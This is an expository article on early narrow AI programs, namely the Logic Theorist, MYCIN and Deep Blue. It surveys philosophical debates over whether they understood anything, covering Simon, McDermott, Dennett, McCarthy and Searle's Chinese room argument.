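# Capability and understanding in early narrow AI: chess, theorem proving and medical diagnosis

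## What the early programs did and what "understanding" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people. A narrow AI performs one kind of task and cannot apply its ability to another. Almost everything the field produced between the 1950s and the 1990s was narrow. By 1997, such programs had proved theorems of formal logic, recommended antibiotics as well as specialists did, and beaten the world chess champion. People had by then been arguing for forty years over whether any of these programs understood what it was doing.

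Theorem provers take a statement in a formal language, together with axioms and rules of inference, and look for a chain of steps from the axioms to the statement. The best-known early one is the Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon. They gave it theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic, and it proved many of them by selective search. *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), a review of Simon's autobiography, recounts how he told his students in January 1956 that he and Newell had invented "a thinking machine". When Simon wrote to Russell, Russell regretted that he and Whitehead had "wasted ten years doing it by hand".

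Expert systems give specialist advice by applying rules or associations collected from human experts. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford University began developing in 1972, gave advice on serious bacterial infections. A physician typed answers to its questions about a patient, and the program then listed likely organisms and recommended a course of drugs. In a 1979 blind comparison, outside specialists rated its drug choices for meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford physicians.

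Chess programs take a position and return a move. Deep Blue, IBM's purpose-built chess computer, could examine 200 million positions a second. It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) discusses the 1997 result from the perspectives of chess and computing.

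| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | Simon announces the Logic Theorist to his class |
| 1957 | Simon forecasts a computer chess champion within ten years |
| 1972 | Work on MYCIN begins |
| 1974 | Shortliffe's dissertation describes the working program |
| 1979 | Specialists compare MYCIN's drug choices with those of physicians |
| 1996 | Kasparov beats Deep Blue |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov |

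None of the three programs could do any part of another's work. Simon thought that critics made too much of this. In an interview with Stewart (1994), *Herbert A. Simon*, he complained that when you tell people your computer plays good chess, they ask whether it can do hopscotch. He and Newell had tried early on to write a program that wasn't limited to a single subject. Their General Problem Solver, written a year or two after the Logic Theorist, compared the present situation with the desired one and looked for a tool that would reduce the difference. It could work on many kinds of problems, though people had to supply the differences and the tools for each.

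### Why the tasks seemed to need a mind

On 14 November 1957, Simon told a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". The talk was joint work with Newell and was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces long passages of it in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), including four forecasts for the next ten years. Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion unless the rules barred it, that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that one would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

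The forecasts rested on a distinction between two sorts of problem. A well-structured problem is one that people can state in numbers and solve by a known, feasible computation. Most of the decisions that managers face are ill-structured, because the goal is vague, the important factors are not numerical, or no workable procedure exists. People handle such problems by judgement and intuition. Simon and Newell believed they had found out that people do this by using heuristics, rules of thumb that direct a search towards promising steps without guaranteeing success. Their main example was the Logic Theorist, which used heuristics to search for proofs, an activity that people called creative, unlike checking a proof.

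Chess fitted the pattern well. Simon explained to Stewart that if a player has about 20 possible moves and the opponent has 20 replies to each, there are 400 possibilities. After the player's next move there are 8,000, far more than a person can look through, and no computer could ever look through the whole game. Grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities. It therefore seemed that a champion program would have to know where to look, as a grandmaster does. Knowing where to look is a large part of what people mean by understanding chess, so a champion program would have to understand the game.

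In *Letter to the Editor---Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) answered the mathematician Richard Bellman, who by their account thought their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

The chess forecast came true thirty years late. In 1994, before Deep Blue's victory, Simon told Stewart that he had been "off by a factor of four". His "alibi" was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. In 1996 he gave another explanation in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a Spokesman-Review article on the first Kasparov match. He conceded that he had not foreseen that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring a computer level with the best players. This admission is more interesting because it concerns his reason for making the forecast, not just its timing. The program was supposed to win by choosing where to look, as people do.

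In their half of the 1997 article with Seirawan, Simon and Toshinori Munakata noted that the machine's speed had only doubled between the two matches, which let it look ahead a fraction of a move further, and they credited most of its improvement to added chess knowledge. This is compatible with Simon's earlier emphasis on brute force, which concerned how machines drew level rather than a single year's progress, but it gives knowledge more weight. Gobet, in his obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, recalls that Simon was pleased with the result but disappointed that it had been achieved by brute force. Simon always stood by his forecasts. In the emails of Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again.

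Three beliefs about Deep Blue cannot all be true: that playing chess at the highest level takes thought, that Deep Blue played at that level, and that Deep Blue did not think. Simon rejected the third. "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", he told a reporter in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review. In the same article Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had once classed chess with the creative arts, gave up the first. He said he used to think that chess required thought but now realised that it did not, and that one can bypass deep thinking in chess much as one can fly without flapping one's wings. Both men had the same facts, and no further game could have settled their disagreement.

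### Understanding, care and inner life

Part of the trouble is that people treat three questions as one: whether the program understood its subject, whether it cared about anything, and whether it had an inner life.

Most philosophers start from the rough idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together, which one can do more or less well. Caring means having something at stake, so that how things turn out matters to the agent itself. Having an inner life means having conscious experience, so that there is something it is like to be that agent. A newborn baby presumably has experiences and a good deal at stake but understands almost nothing. Whether something could understand without having experiences or anything at stake is disputed, and a definition should not decide the question in advance.

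When the reporter asked him about Deep Blue, John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, replied that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worries about its next move or about whether the length of the games bores its wife. In a few sentences, he moved through all three ideas, from intelligence to experience to care. Searle may be right that a system must have all three or none, but showing this takes an argument. Simon treated them separately. He told Stewart that the issue of thinking was "very clear" to him, because the program solves the problem that the human solves. When asked whether a machine that simulates an emotion has that emotion, he answered, "I find that hard to decide."

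Ordinary words for the mind make it easy to confuse capability with understanding. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, granted that the computer of his day could learn "after a fashion" and show purposeful behaviour "narrowly defined". Both qualifications are fair, but they don't specify which part of learning or purpose was missing.

### Where understanding might lie

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) offer a more exact vocabulary in *Machine understanding*, a review by researchers in cognitive science, philosophy and computer science. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask that any claim about it specify both. The question "Did MYCIN understand medicine?" is unclear about both. The system might be the program alone, or the program together with the physician who examined the patient and typed in the findings. The target might be infectious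 disease, or only the choice of drugs for a short list of infections. A person could reasonably answer yes to the narrowest version of the question and no to the widest.

Chen and colleagues then sort accounts of understanding into two main kinds. Ability-based accounts define understanding by what a system can do, such as answer questions, predict, solve problems and cope with new cases. Model-based accounts define it by what the system has inside, such as a representation whose structure matches that of the target. Either kind can carry an extra requirement. One, about history (Chen and colleagues call it etiology), is that the ability or representation came about through some suitable connection with the target. Another, about experience, is that the system feels or has felt something.

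Their worked example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the time in a table of recorded observations and returns the distance beside it. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. This gives 4.9 metres for one second and 19.6 metres for two. The formula leaves out air resistance, so a table of real measurements can be more accurate for the times it contains. On one test, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%. The question is which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects.

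Anyone who equates understanding with the test score must answer LOOK-UP. But an ability-based account can use more than one test. If the table has entries for one second and two seconds but none for one and a half, EQUATION gives 11.0 metres for the missing time, while LOOK-UP gives nothing. If the ability that matters is handling new cases, EQUATION does better, and we can tell this without looking inside either program.

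A model-based account leads to the same conclusion for a different reason, even if the two programs give identical answers on every case tried. EQUATION contains an explicit statement of how distance depends on time, with distance quadrupling when time doubles. In LOOK-UP, that relation is at best implicit in a column of figures.

The demand about history complicates the comparison. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, the table has a direct link to real falling objects, air resistance included, and may deserve credit for understanding something much narrower than gravity. The example leaves open where EQUATION's formula came from, so judging that program requires a fact that the test scores do not supply. The demand about experience does not readily distinguish the two programs. Chen and colleagues report that philosophers disagree over whether understanding requires consciousness.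 Earlier writers tended to dismiss the idea, while some recent ones think that consciously imagining a thing adds to one's grasp of it. For example, most people know that the Sun is far bigger than the Earth, but they still learn something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn.

Each of the main accounts of understanding has a weakness that matters for the early programs. A system may contain a representation without using it. We would hesitate to say that a student understood Newton's law of gravitation if she regularly misapplied it, even if a brain scan showed the law encoded in her head. Performance can also mislead, because a finite run of successes never establishes how general the underlying ability is. Neither MYCIN's results on meningitis cases nor six games of chess show how general the program's ability was.

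The requirement about history does not apply equally to the three programs. MYCIN had no direct contact with patients, and any link it had with disease came through the physicians who supplied its rules. It is harder to say what a closer link to chess would be, because the game, or at least the part Deep Blue played, consists only of positions and moves.

Chen and colleagues conclude more broadly that people who agree on every fact about a system can still talk past each other, because one treats something as evidence of understanding while another treats it as understanding itself. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise traces such debates more to differing assumptions about what understanding requires than to disagreement about the facts. It cautions that clarifying the concepts is not enough to determine whether a system understands, since one also has to know how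 the system works and where it fails.

### Three views of the early programs

Three views have dominated the argument. The first is that the programs understood a little, each in its own small field. Simon held a strong form of this view, and the computer scientist Drew McDermott defended a milder one against the many people he described in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) as "rushing to assure us" that the machine was not intelligent. The second, whose best-known defender is Searle, is that following rules on symbols is never understanding, however good the answers. The third, which owes most to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is that understanding needs skill, a world in which to exercise it and something at stake. The scheme of Chen and colleagues has no separate category for this last condition, which requires a system to care about something. Neither a suitable history nor a capacity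 for experience obviously meets that requirement.

In chess, the views differ on whether it matters how a machine finds its moves if the moves are good. In theorem proving, the question is whether a program can find a proof without understanding it, and in medical diagnosis, whether expert-level answers show any knowledge of disease. These questions rest on a disagreement about how human experts think. Simon believed that experts also work by search and recognition, in which case the programs differ from them in degree. If experts do something else, similar results are much weaker evidence that the programs understand. Researchers also disagree about whether a program that learns its own concepts is more capable of understanding than one that gets them from its makers, and whether having a goal, such as checkmate, is any part of caring whether one wins.

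## The view that the programs understood a little

After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, many commentators argued that the machine had no intelligence at all, because it searched "blindly" through millions of move sequences without understanding the positions. McDermott had told his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In an essay after the match, he agreed that the machine was not really intelligent, but he thought the commentators gave the wrong reason.

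### Intelligence from unintelligent parts

McDermott argues that an explanation of intelligence has to reach parts that are not themselves intelligent. Saying that part of a grandmaster's brain understands chess doesn't explain her skill, because we would still have to ask how that part works. Each neuron in the brain carries out hundreds of tiny operations a second, and none of these operations is intelligent by itself. The computations of a truly intelligent computer would therefore look as unintelligent as Deep Blue's, so we can't tell whether a machine is intelligent by checking whether its individual computations are.

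McDermott answered the objection that grandmasters do not look at 200 million positions a second by asking how anyone knew. The usual answer was that grandmasters are not aware of doing so, but people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds. He compared chess with hearing. Most speech-recognition programs at the time used hidden Markov models, which work out the most probable words behind a series of sounds. Hearing a word and finding it familiar doesn't reveal how the brain recognizes it, so introspection cannot rule out that the brain uses something like a hidden Markov model too.

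McDermott suspected that grandmasters search differently from Deep Blue. He imagined that most of their skill came from comparing the current position with 10,000 others they had studied. The right one would simply occur to the player, and we would call this insight. If a computer did the same, we would see it laboriously check the positions, and the process would no longer seem insightful. He concluded that if the unconscious process gives intelligent results, an explicit process that gives the same results is intelligent too.

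Some people dislike this kind of explanation even when they admit that it may be right. In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), Dennett recalls a debate at Tufts University ten years earlier over programs meant to understand ordinary language. The linguist Noam Chomsky conceded that human understanding might rest on hundreds or thousands of improvised devices working together, but he thought this would be a shame because psychology would then not be "interesting". Marvin Minsky, founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied that psychology might turn out to be like engineering. McDermott expected much the same. He credited the progress in chess to many small improvements and did not foresee a grand theory of thought.

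McDermott's argument is a good answer to the commentators, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue had any intelligence, since a pocket calculator also consists of unintelligent parts. His point about neurons answers people who call a search blind because no single step involves insight, as the same is true of a brain. It doesn't answer those who mean that the search wastes effort on hopeless lines of play, because players really do differ in this respect.

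McDermott called Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could win a game of chess, but it could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won. He took breadth to be the essence of intelligence. Yet he also called the machine a "little bit" intelligent, because it knew a tremendous amount about a tiny area. The two statements are compatible, since a machine can have some intelligence without having enough to be called intelligent. As evidence of its knowledge, he pointed out that chess masters could follow a log of its computations. IBM's team refused to give Kasparov the logs during the match, and McDermott thought that handing them over would have been like bugging the room where Kasparov discussed strategy. The logs show that the program worked with distinctions that matter in chess, though people had chosen many of them.

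McDermott also reversed Hofstadter's comparison between chess and flight. He said that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap. Hofstadter likened thinking to flapping, which is one way of getting a result, while McDermott likened it to flying, which is the result. The comparison cannot settle which of them was right, because each had already decided what "thinking" means.

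### Symbols and selective search

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon proposed that unintelligent parts can produce intelligence when they are arranged as a physical symbol system. They defined this as a machine that holds physical patterns called symbols, combines them into structures called expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect that object or behave in ways that depend on it. In a chess program, for example, a record of the white queen's square designates the queen because the moves the program considers depend on that record. The system interprets an expression that designates a process by carrying out that process.

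Their hypothesis was that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" meant that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. The hypothesis doesn't imply that every program is intelligent, just as cell theory doesn't imply that every heap of cells is alive.

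Newell and Simon offered this as a claim about nature that evidence could overturn. They compared it with the germ theory of disease, which led biologists to look for the germ behind a given disease. AI researchers likewise took a task that seemed to need intelligence and tried to write a program for it. By 1976 researchers had written scores of such programs, and psychologists had used similar ones to model how people solve problems. Newell and Simon also cited the lack of a comparably specific rival theory as support for their own.

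This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the hypothesis is about general intelligence and the programs were narrow. Each success shows that symbols can produce good behaviour in one field. Newell and Simon extrapolated from these successes to human breadth on the grounds that no limit had yet become apparent. They acknowledged that few programs worked at expert level and that the chess programs played like competent amateurs. They also measured intelligence by a system's ability to reach its ends despite variations and difficulties in its surroundings, and noted that people can foresee the variations accurately when a task is limited in scope. If the designer has foreseen everything, the task does little to test whether the program can cope with surprises, which is close to McDermott's complaint about narrowness.

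Their account of how a symbol system solves problems bears more directly on Deep Blue. They illustrated it with simple algebra. To solve 5*X* + 3 = 2*X* + 9, a program could try one number after another until one fits. A better program would compare the equation with the target form, *X* = something, and remove whatever doesn't belong. It subtracts 2*X* from both sides, leaving 3*X* + 3 = 9, then subtracts 3 and divides by 3 to get *X* = 2, without taking a wrong step. If a program follows *B* branches at every point and looks *D* steps ahead, its search tree grows as *B*^*D*. In the algebra problem *B* is 1, so the tree doesn't branch, whereas in chess *B* is about 20.

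On this account, intelligence means choosing well what to try next, and a system with enough knowledge goes almost straight to its goal. Newell and Simon therefore warned against using a computer's speed to make up for its lack of knowledge. They thought experience had made brute force a much less promising approach to chess, though they knew of no theoretical reason why it couldn't produce good play.

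Deep Blue's success made this position awkward for Simon. If a grandmaster considers about a hundred possibilities to find a good move and a machine has to search hundreds of millions, then by the standard of 1976 the machine shows far less intelligence. Simon nevertheless called Deep Blue a thinker because it was selective. In the article carried by The Spokesman-Review, he said that human thought combines a great capacity for recognition with an ability to search selectively. Deep Blue had a sophisticated way of evaluating positions and could discard useless possibilities, so it combined brute force with selectivity, as people do in different proportions. This makes his verdict consistent with his earlier theory, but it also means that Deep Blue's enormous speed, which people found most impressive, adds nothing to the case for calling it a thinker.

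Dennett thought that even the contrast between search and insight was mistaken. In *Higher Games*, an essay for MIT Technology Review (2007), he described Kasparov's brain as, "so far as we know", a massively parallel search engine with excellent heuristics for pruning, or cutting off unlikely branches without examining them. He granted that Kasparov could ignore huge parts of the tree that Deep Blue had to search, so their search trees must have had very different shapes. But Deep Blue also pruned, because the whole tree was too large for it to search. Its designers had done much of its analysis in advance, and Kasparov had likewise inherited the work of generations of players, coaches and writers. Dennett argued that saying Kasparov used intuition means only that he didn't know how his good moves came to him.

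Dennett concluded that, since nobody knows how Kasparov's brain plays chess, there is no evidence that its methods are very unlike Deep Blue's. But if nobody knows, nobody is entitled to call the brain a search engine either, and Dennett's main support for doing so is that no one has described an alternative. There was also some evidence of a difference. In 1976 Newell and Simon had already cited research suggesting that a master recognises something like 50,000 patterns on the board, and they treated recognition as a substitute for search. But human experts' pattern recognition may just be a very effective kind of pruning, and introspection will not settle whether it is, as McDermott had said.

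### Ascribing beliefs to machines

The arguments so far have been about what happens inside a machine. Dennett also approached the question from outside, using what he called the intentional stance. It means predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent that acts sensibly given its beliefs and goals. His well-known example is a chess programmer's complaint that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful because an opponent who hears it can prepare to chase the queen around the board. Yet no line of the program need contain anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency comes from many other instructions working together, and it may be easier to see in the program's games than in its code.

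Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) gives a blunt version of the idea, in which beliefs and intentions are only theories we use to understand how a person or computer works, not properties of either. On that reading, there is no further question of whether the chess program really wants anything. Because the reading applies equally to people, it is hard to accept for anyone who is sure they have beliefs whether or not someone else finds it useful to say so.

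John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, held in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Someone with a complete listing of a program could in principle simulate every step without ascribing beliefs to it, but the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and the program's exact state at a given moment is usually hidden. A programmer often finds a fault faster by asking which false belief would explain it.

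McCarthy took an example from his own heating system. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken; the downstairs controller had tried to turn off the water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. This way of talking also works for the programs described earlier. If a physician mistypes a laboratory result and MYCIN recommends a strange drug, the quickest explanation is that it believes the patient has an infection that he does not have.

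McCarthy illustrated his claim with a thermostat, the simplest case he could find, and admitted that he chose it partly as a provocation. The thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He wrote *B*(*s*, *p*) for the statement that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. For the thermostat, *B* pairs its states with just three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. McCarthy also gave it the goal of keeping the room all right. He gave it no beliefs about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on.

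McCarthy judged a whole assignment of beliefs, *B*, rather than defining belief one sentence at a time. He asked whether the beliefs are reasonably consistent, whether they come from observation or follow from other beliefs, and whether the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. If two assignments explain the same behaviour, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs. A stone gets no beliefs, because it neither changes nor behaves and so none are needed to explain it. Complexity alone does not justify ascribing beliefs to a machine. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe them to a car, although a car is far more complicated than a thermostat.

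### Competence without comprehension

People now often use Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" to describe what computers do. He developed the idea by comparing Charles Darwin with Alan Turing, the mathematician who in 1936 described a machine that could carry out any computation. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009), he took the title phrase from a Victorian critic of Darwin, who was scandalised by the idea that one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Turing's parallel idea was that a perfect computing machine doesn't need to know what arithmetic is.

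Dennett gives a fuller statement in *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, a 2012 essay for The Atlantic. He writes that the word "computer" used to mean a clerk who calculated tables and had to understand some mathematics to do the job. In his account, Turing took such a clerk as his model and broke the work into smaller and smaller steps until no step required understanding. If a clerk had trouble telling a row of eleven nines from a row of ten, for instance, Turing could replace that act of recognition with several simpler ones. The remaining operations were purely mechanical, so a machine could perform them.

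Readers who stop here conclude that computers perform well and understand nothing. The blog Universal Machine's *#Darwin and #Turing's perfect and beautiful machine* (2012) summarises the essay by saying that evolution doesn't comprehend what it is doing, "just as a computer has no comprehension". A summary of Dennett's ideas on Big Think says that competence does not require comprehension and that neither evolution nor today's computers are self-aware. The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, a review of one of his later books, explains the slogan by saying that computers can calculate without understanding arithmetic. None of these misquotes Dennett, and the last two go on to say more about how minds arose. But people who use the slogan against machines leave out the part of the argument that Dennett cared about most.

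Dennett also wanted to show how understanding could be built up from simpler abilities. In a talk published by Big Think, he argued that comprehension is an effect of many competences, not an independent source of them. His Atlantic essay starts with a computer's central processor, which doesn't really know what addition is but reliably adds when instructed to, and so, in Dennett's deliberately casual word, "sorta" understands addition. Several levels up, the operating system sorta understands that it is checking for errors. With billions of such parts, a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. Each level can rely on the one below to do its job well enough. If engineers continue in this way, Dennett thought, they will eventually have parts so capable that what they build from them deserves to be called comprehending.

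Dennett wrote that "real" understanding in robots was still to come, and that the chess program did not really understand the threat to its queen. But he denied that there is a principled line above which true comprehension begins, even in people. He said that a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" only "sorta" understands her own sentence, and that he himself only sorta understood *E* = *mc*².

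The comparison with evolution supports this view somewhat. There was no first dog, only a long series of animals that were more and more like dogs. Humans also descend from creatures that understood much less, and unless comprehension arrived in a single jump, some of those creatures must have had a little of it. This is a good reason to think that understanding can come in degrees, but a weaker reason to think that a chess program has any, because the program did not descend from those creatures, and resembling one of them in a single skill may not be enough.

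### Whether the view makes understanding too cheap

The standard objection to all these arguments is that they let mental words apply to almost anything. Searle made it in *Minds, Brains, and Science*, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). He claimed to admire McCarthy's courage in saying that almost any problem-solving machine has beliefs. He recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy named the three given above. The joke works because most people feel that if a thermostat has beliefs, then having beliefs is not what they thought it was, and it means little to say that a chess program has them too.

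Another worry is that mental language could mislead listeners. Someone who hears that MYCIN believes a patient has meningitis may well suppose that it knows what a patient is. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* treats the use of mental language for computers as a misuse that began with Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical calculating engine in the 1830s, and places McCarthy in the same tradition. In 1842, Babbage's associate Ada Lovelace was already warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers.

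McCarthy partly answered both complaints by ascribing mental qualities one at a time. He refused to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X", because he thought the machines of his day had "varied little minds" with a few qualities each. He did not think that believing something requires understanding it. He held that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but saw no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold", since those words belong to our language. He found understanding difficult to define, but tentatively suggested that it involves knowing a body of facts, including general laws from which one can deduce the answers to questions. A thermostat clearly fails that test, so Searle's joke, which makes McCarthy's standard for belief look too low, does not show that his standard for understanding is too low as well. A theorem prover does rather well on the test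 in its own field, since all it does is deduce results from axioms.

The more general reply is that understanding comes in degrees, so crediting a program with a little of it is not an extravagant claim. Newell and Simon likewise wrote that intelligence is "not an all-or-none matter". But a quality can vary by degrees and still be wholly absent from some things. A critic can agree that people understand chess to very different extents and still hold that a program does not understand it at all. Answering this critic requires an independent reason for putting programs and people on the same scale. Simon thought that both work by recognition and selective search. Dennett's reason was that both consist of mindless parts, but this is also true of many things that understand nothing.

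The reply is also uninformative unless someone says what the programs had a little of. *Understanding Is a Process* usefully suggests that researchers probe a system's successes and failures along several dimensions of understanding instead of looking for a single yes or no. The paper is mainly about language, but researchers can do the same for chess without asking a program to hold a conversation. Dennett's essay for MIT Technology Review describes a suitable test, although he did not propose it as one. The former world champion Bobby Fischer had suggested placing the major pieces at random on the back row at the start of each game, in the same order for both sides. This would make almost all memorised openings useless, and players would have to rely on general principles much earlier. Dennett thought it far from clear whether the change would favour people or computers, since that depends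 on which of them relies more on rote memory. A program that kept its strength under Fischer's rules would have a better claim to understand chess than one that played much worse, at least for anyone who accepts that performance can be evidence of understanding.

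## The view that following rules on symbols is never understanding

Searle accepted that people understand things more or less well, but he held that computers understand nothing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he wrote that he understood stories in English, less well in French, less again in German, and not at all in Chinese. He thought that computers have no understanding of stories in any language, just as he had none of stories in Chinese.

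### The Chinese room

Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them too. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind. His example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers know that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could answer questions about such unstated details because it contained a representation of what people generally know about restaurants.

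Searle then imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back when he receives certain others. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the ordinary way. His answers in the two languages look equally good from outside, but he knows that the English story is about a hamburger and doesn't know that the Chinese one is a story at all.

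In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), an article for Scientific American, Searle set out the reasoning as premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols without any reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough, by itself, to give them meaning.

Conclusion: running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

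The story of the room supports only the third premise. Searle took the first from the definition of a program and treated the second as an obvious fact. His conclusion is narrower than people often suppose, because it allows that machines can think. He regarded the brain as a machine that does, and he left open whether someone might build another out of silicon. But he believed that brains produce thought through their biochemistry, and that any other thinking thing would need equivalent causal powers, which he held that a program alone cannot supply.

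Searle often compared simulated thought with simulated digestion. Nobody expects a computer model of a stomach to digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a computer model of understanding to understand anything. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a computer that simulates someone adding two numbers does seem to add them, and critics think understanding is more like addition than like digestion. Searle replied that even the sum exists only for the people who read the machine's output as numbers.

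### The chess room

During the 1996 match, Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, said that he could sense the beginnings of intelligence in Deep Blue's play. Searle replied, in the Spokesman-Review article, that he could say the same of his pocket calculator. He could once outwit it by dividing 10 by 3 and multiplying by 3, which gave 9.999999, but the designers had since found tricks to prevent this. He called Deep Blue "just a hunk of junk that somebody's designed". He said that chess is mathematically trivial because nothing about the position is hidden and there is always a best move. In his view, people find the game interesting because they can't see the solution, and a machine that plays it better than they do is no more important than a calculator that adds better.

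The calculator example is a good reply to the view that beating people at a task proves understanding. It is a weaker reply to Simon, who called Deep Blue a thinker because it searched selectively, which a calculator does not do. In the same interview, Searle also said that an intelligent machine must be conscious. This goes beyond the Chinese room argument, because none of its three premises is about consciousness. Someone could accept the argument and still think that a suitable machine might understand without having any experiences.

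Searle returned to Deep Blue in 1999, when he reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. He imagined a man in a locked room who knows nothing about chess. The man receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a chessboard, looks up what to do in a book, and hands back other symbols. If the book is good enough, he wins. People outside conclude that he is a strong player, but he does not understand chess. Searle argued that no computer understands chess merely by running the same program.

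Kasparov was looking at a board, planning, and no doubt sometimes thinking about earlier matches or what defeat would mean. Searle wrote that nothing remotely like this happened in Deep Blue. The machine assigned numbers to the positions at the end of each line of play and selected the symbol for the move that led to the highest number. In his view, the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers.

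The chess version makes the man's ignorance easy to imagine but hides how much work he would have to do. At one position a second, he would need more than six years to get through the 200 million that Deep Blue examined in one second. He might also learn something in that time. *Jon Searle*, a 2002 post on the blog ImperialViolet, suggests that he would notice that some symbols behave like coordinates, draw a grid and gradually become good at the game. Searle could accept this, because his argument concerns only what the man gets from following the rules, and here the man would have worked out the game for himself.

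### Intrinsic, derived and as-if meaning

Searle's diagnosis rests on a distinction between kinds of intentionality, the property of being about something. When Kasparov worries about his queen, his thought has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about the queen whether or not anyone else interprets it. A printed chess diagram has derived intentionality, because it is about a queen only in that people use a certain mark to stand for one. In a 2006 interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, the philosopher John Haugeland made the same distinction, using the terms "original" and "derivative" intentionality. As-if intentionality is the usual name for a third case, in which nothing is really about anything, as when people say that an automatic door knows when to open. Searle thought that this was only a metaphor.

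A chess program involves both derived and as-if intentionality. The pattern in its memory that stands for the queen has derived meaning, because the programmers decided what it would represent. People who complain that a program thinks it should get its queen out early are ascribing a belief to it, which Searle considered merely as-if. He had no objection to such talk, and allowed that Deep Blue was more intelligent than Kasparov in the sense that it got better results. But he thought that people who treated this as a discovery about minds had confused this sense of "intelligent" with the one that applies to minds. Dennett, whose intentional stance centers on the usefulness of ascribing beliefs, did not accept that people have an intrinsic kind of belief that machines lack.

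Searle extended the Chinese room story in 1990 to show that a computer's symbols have no meaning of their own. He imagined getting bored in the room and deciding to interpret the symbols as chess moves, while someone looking through the window takes them for stock market predictions. He asked whether the system now means something in Chinese, something about chess, or both. He thought that there was "no limit" to the possible interpretations and that nothing in the symbols could make one of them right. In 1999, he said much the same about Deep Blue, arguing that its symbols could just as well represent baseball plays or dance steps.

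McCarthy noticed that this claim could be tested. In a draft letter to the magazine, *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989), he asked what would happen if someone tried to read a Chinese conversation as a stock-market forecast. If the character for "dog" stands for IBM in the first sentence, it must stand for IBM wherever it appears. Every other character is similarly tied to its earlier uses, so the false reading soon breaks down. Codebreakers rely on this, since a simple substitution cipher in English usually has only one solution once it is longer than about 20 letters. Special rules can save a false reading, but they will eventually be about as long as the text.

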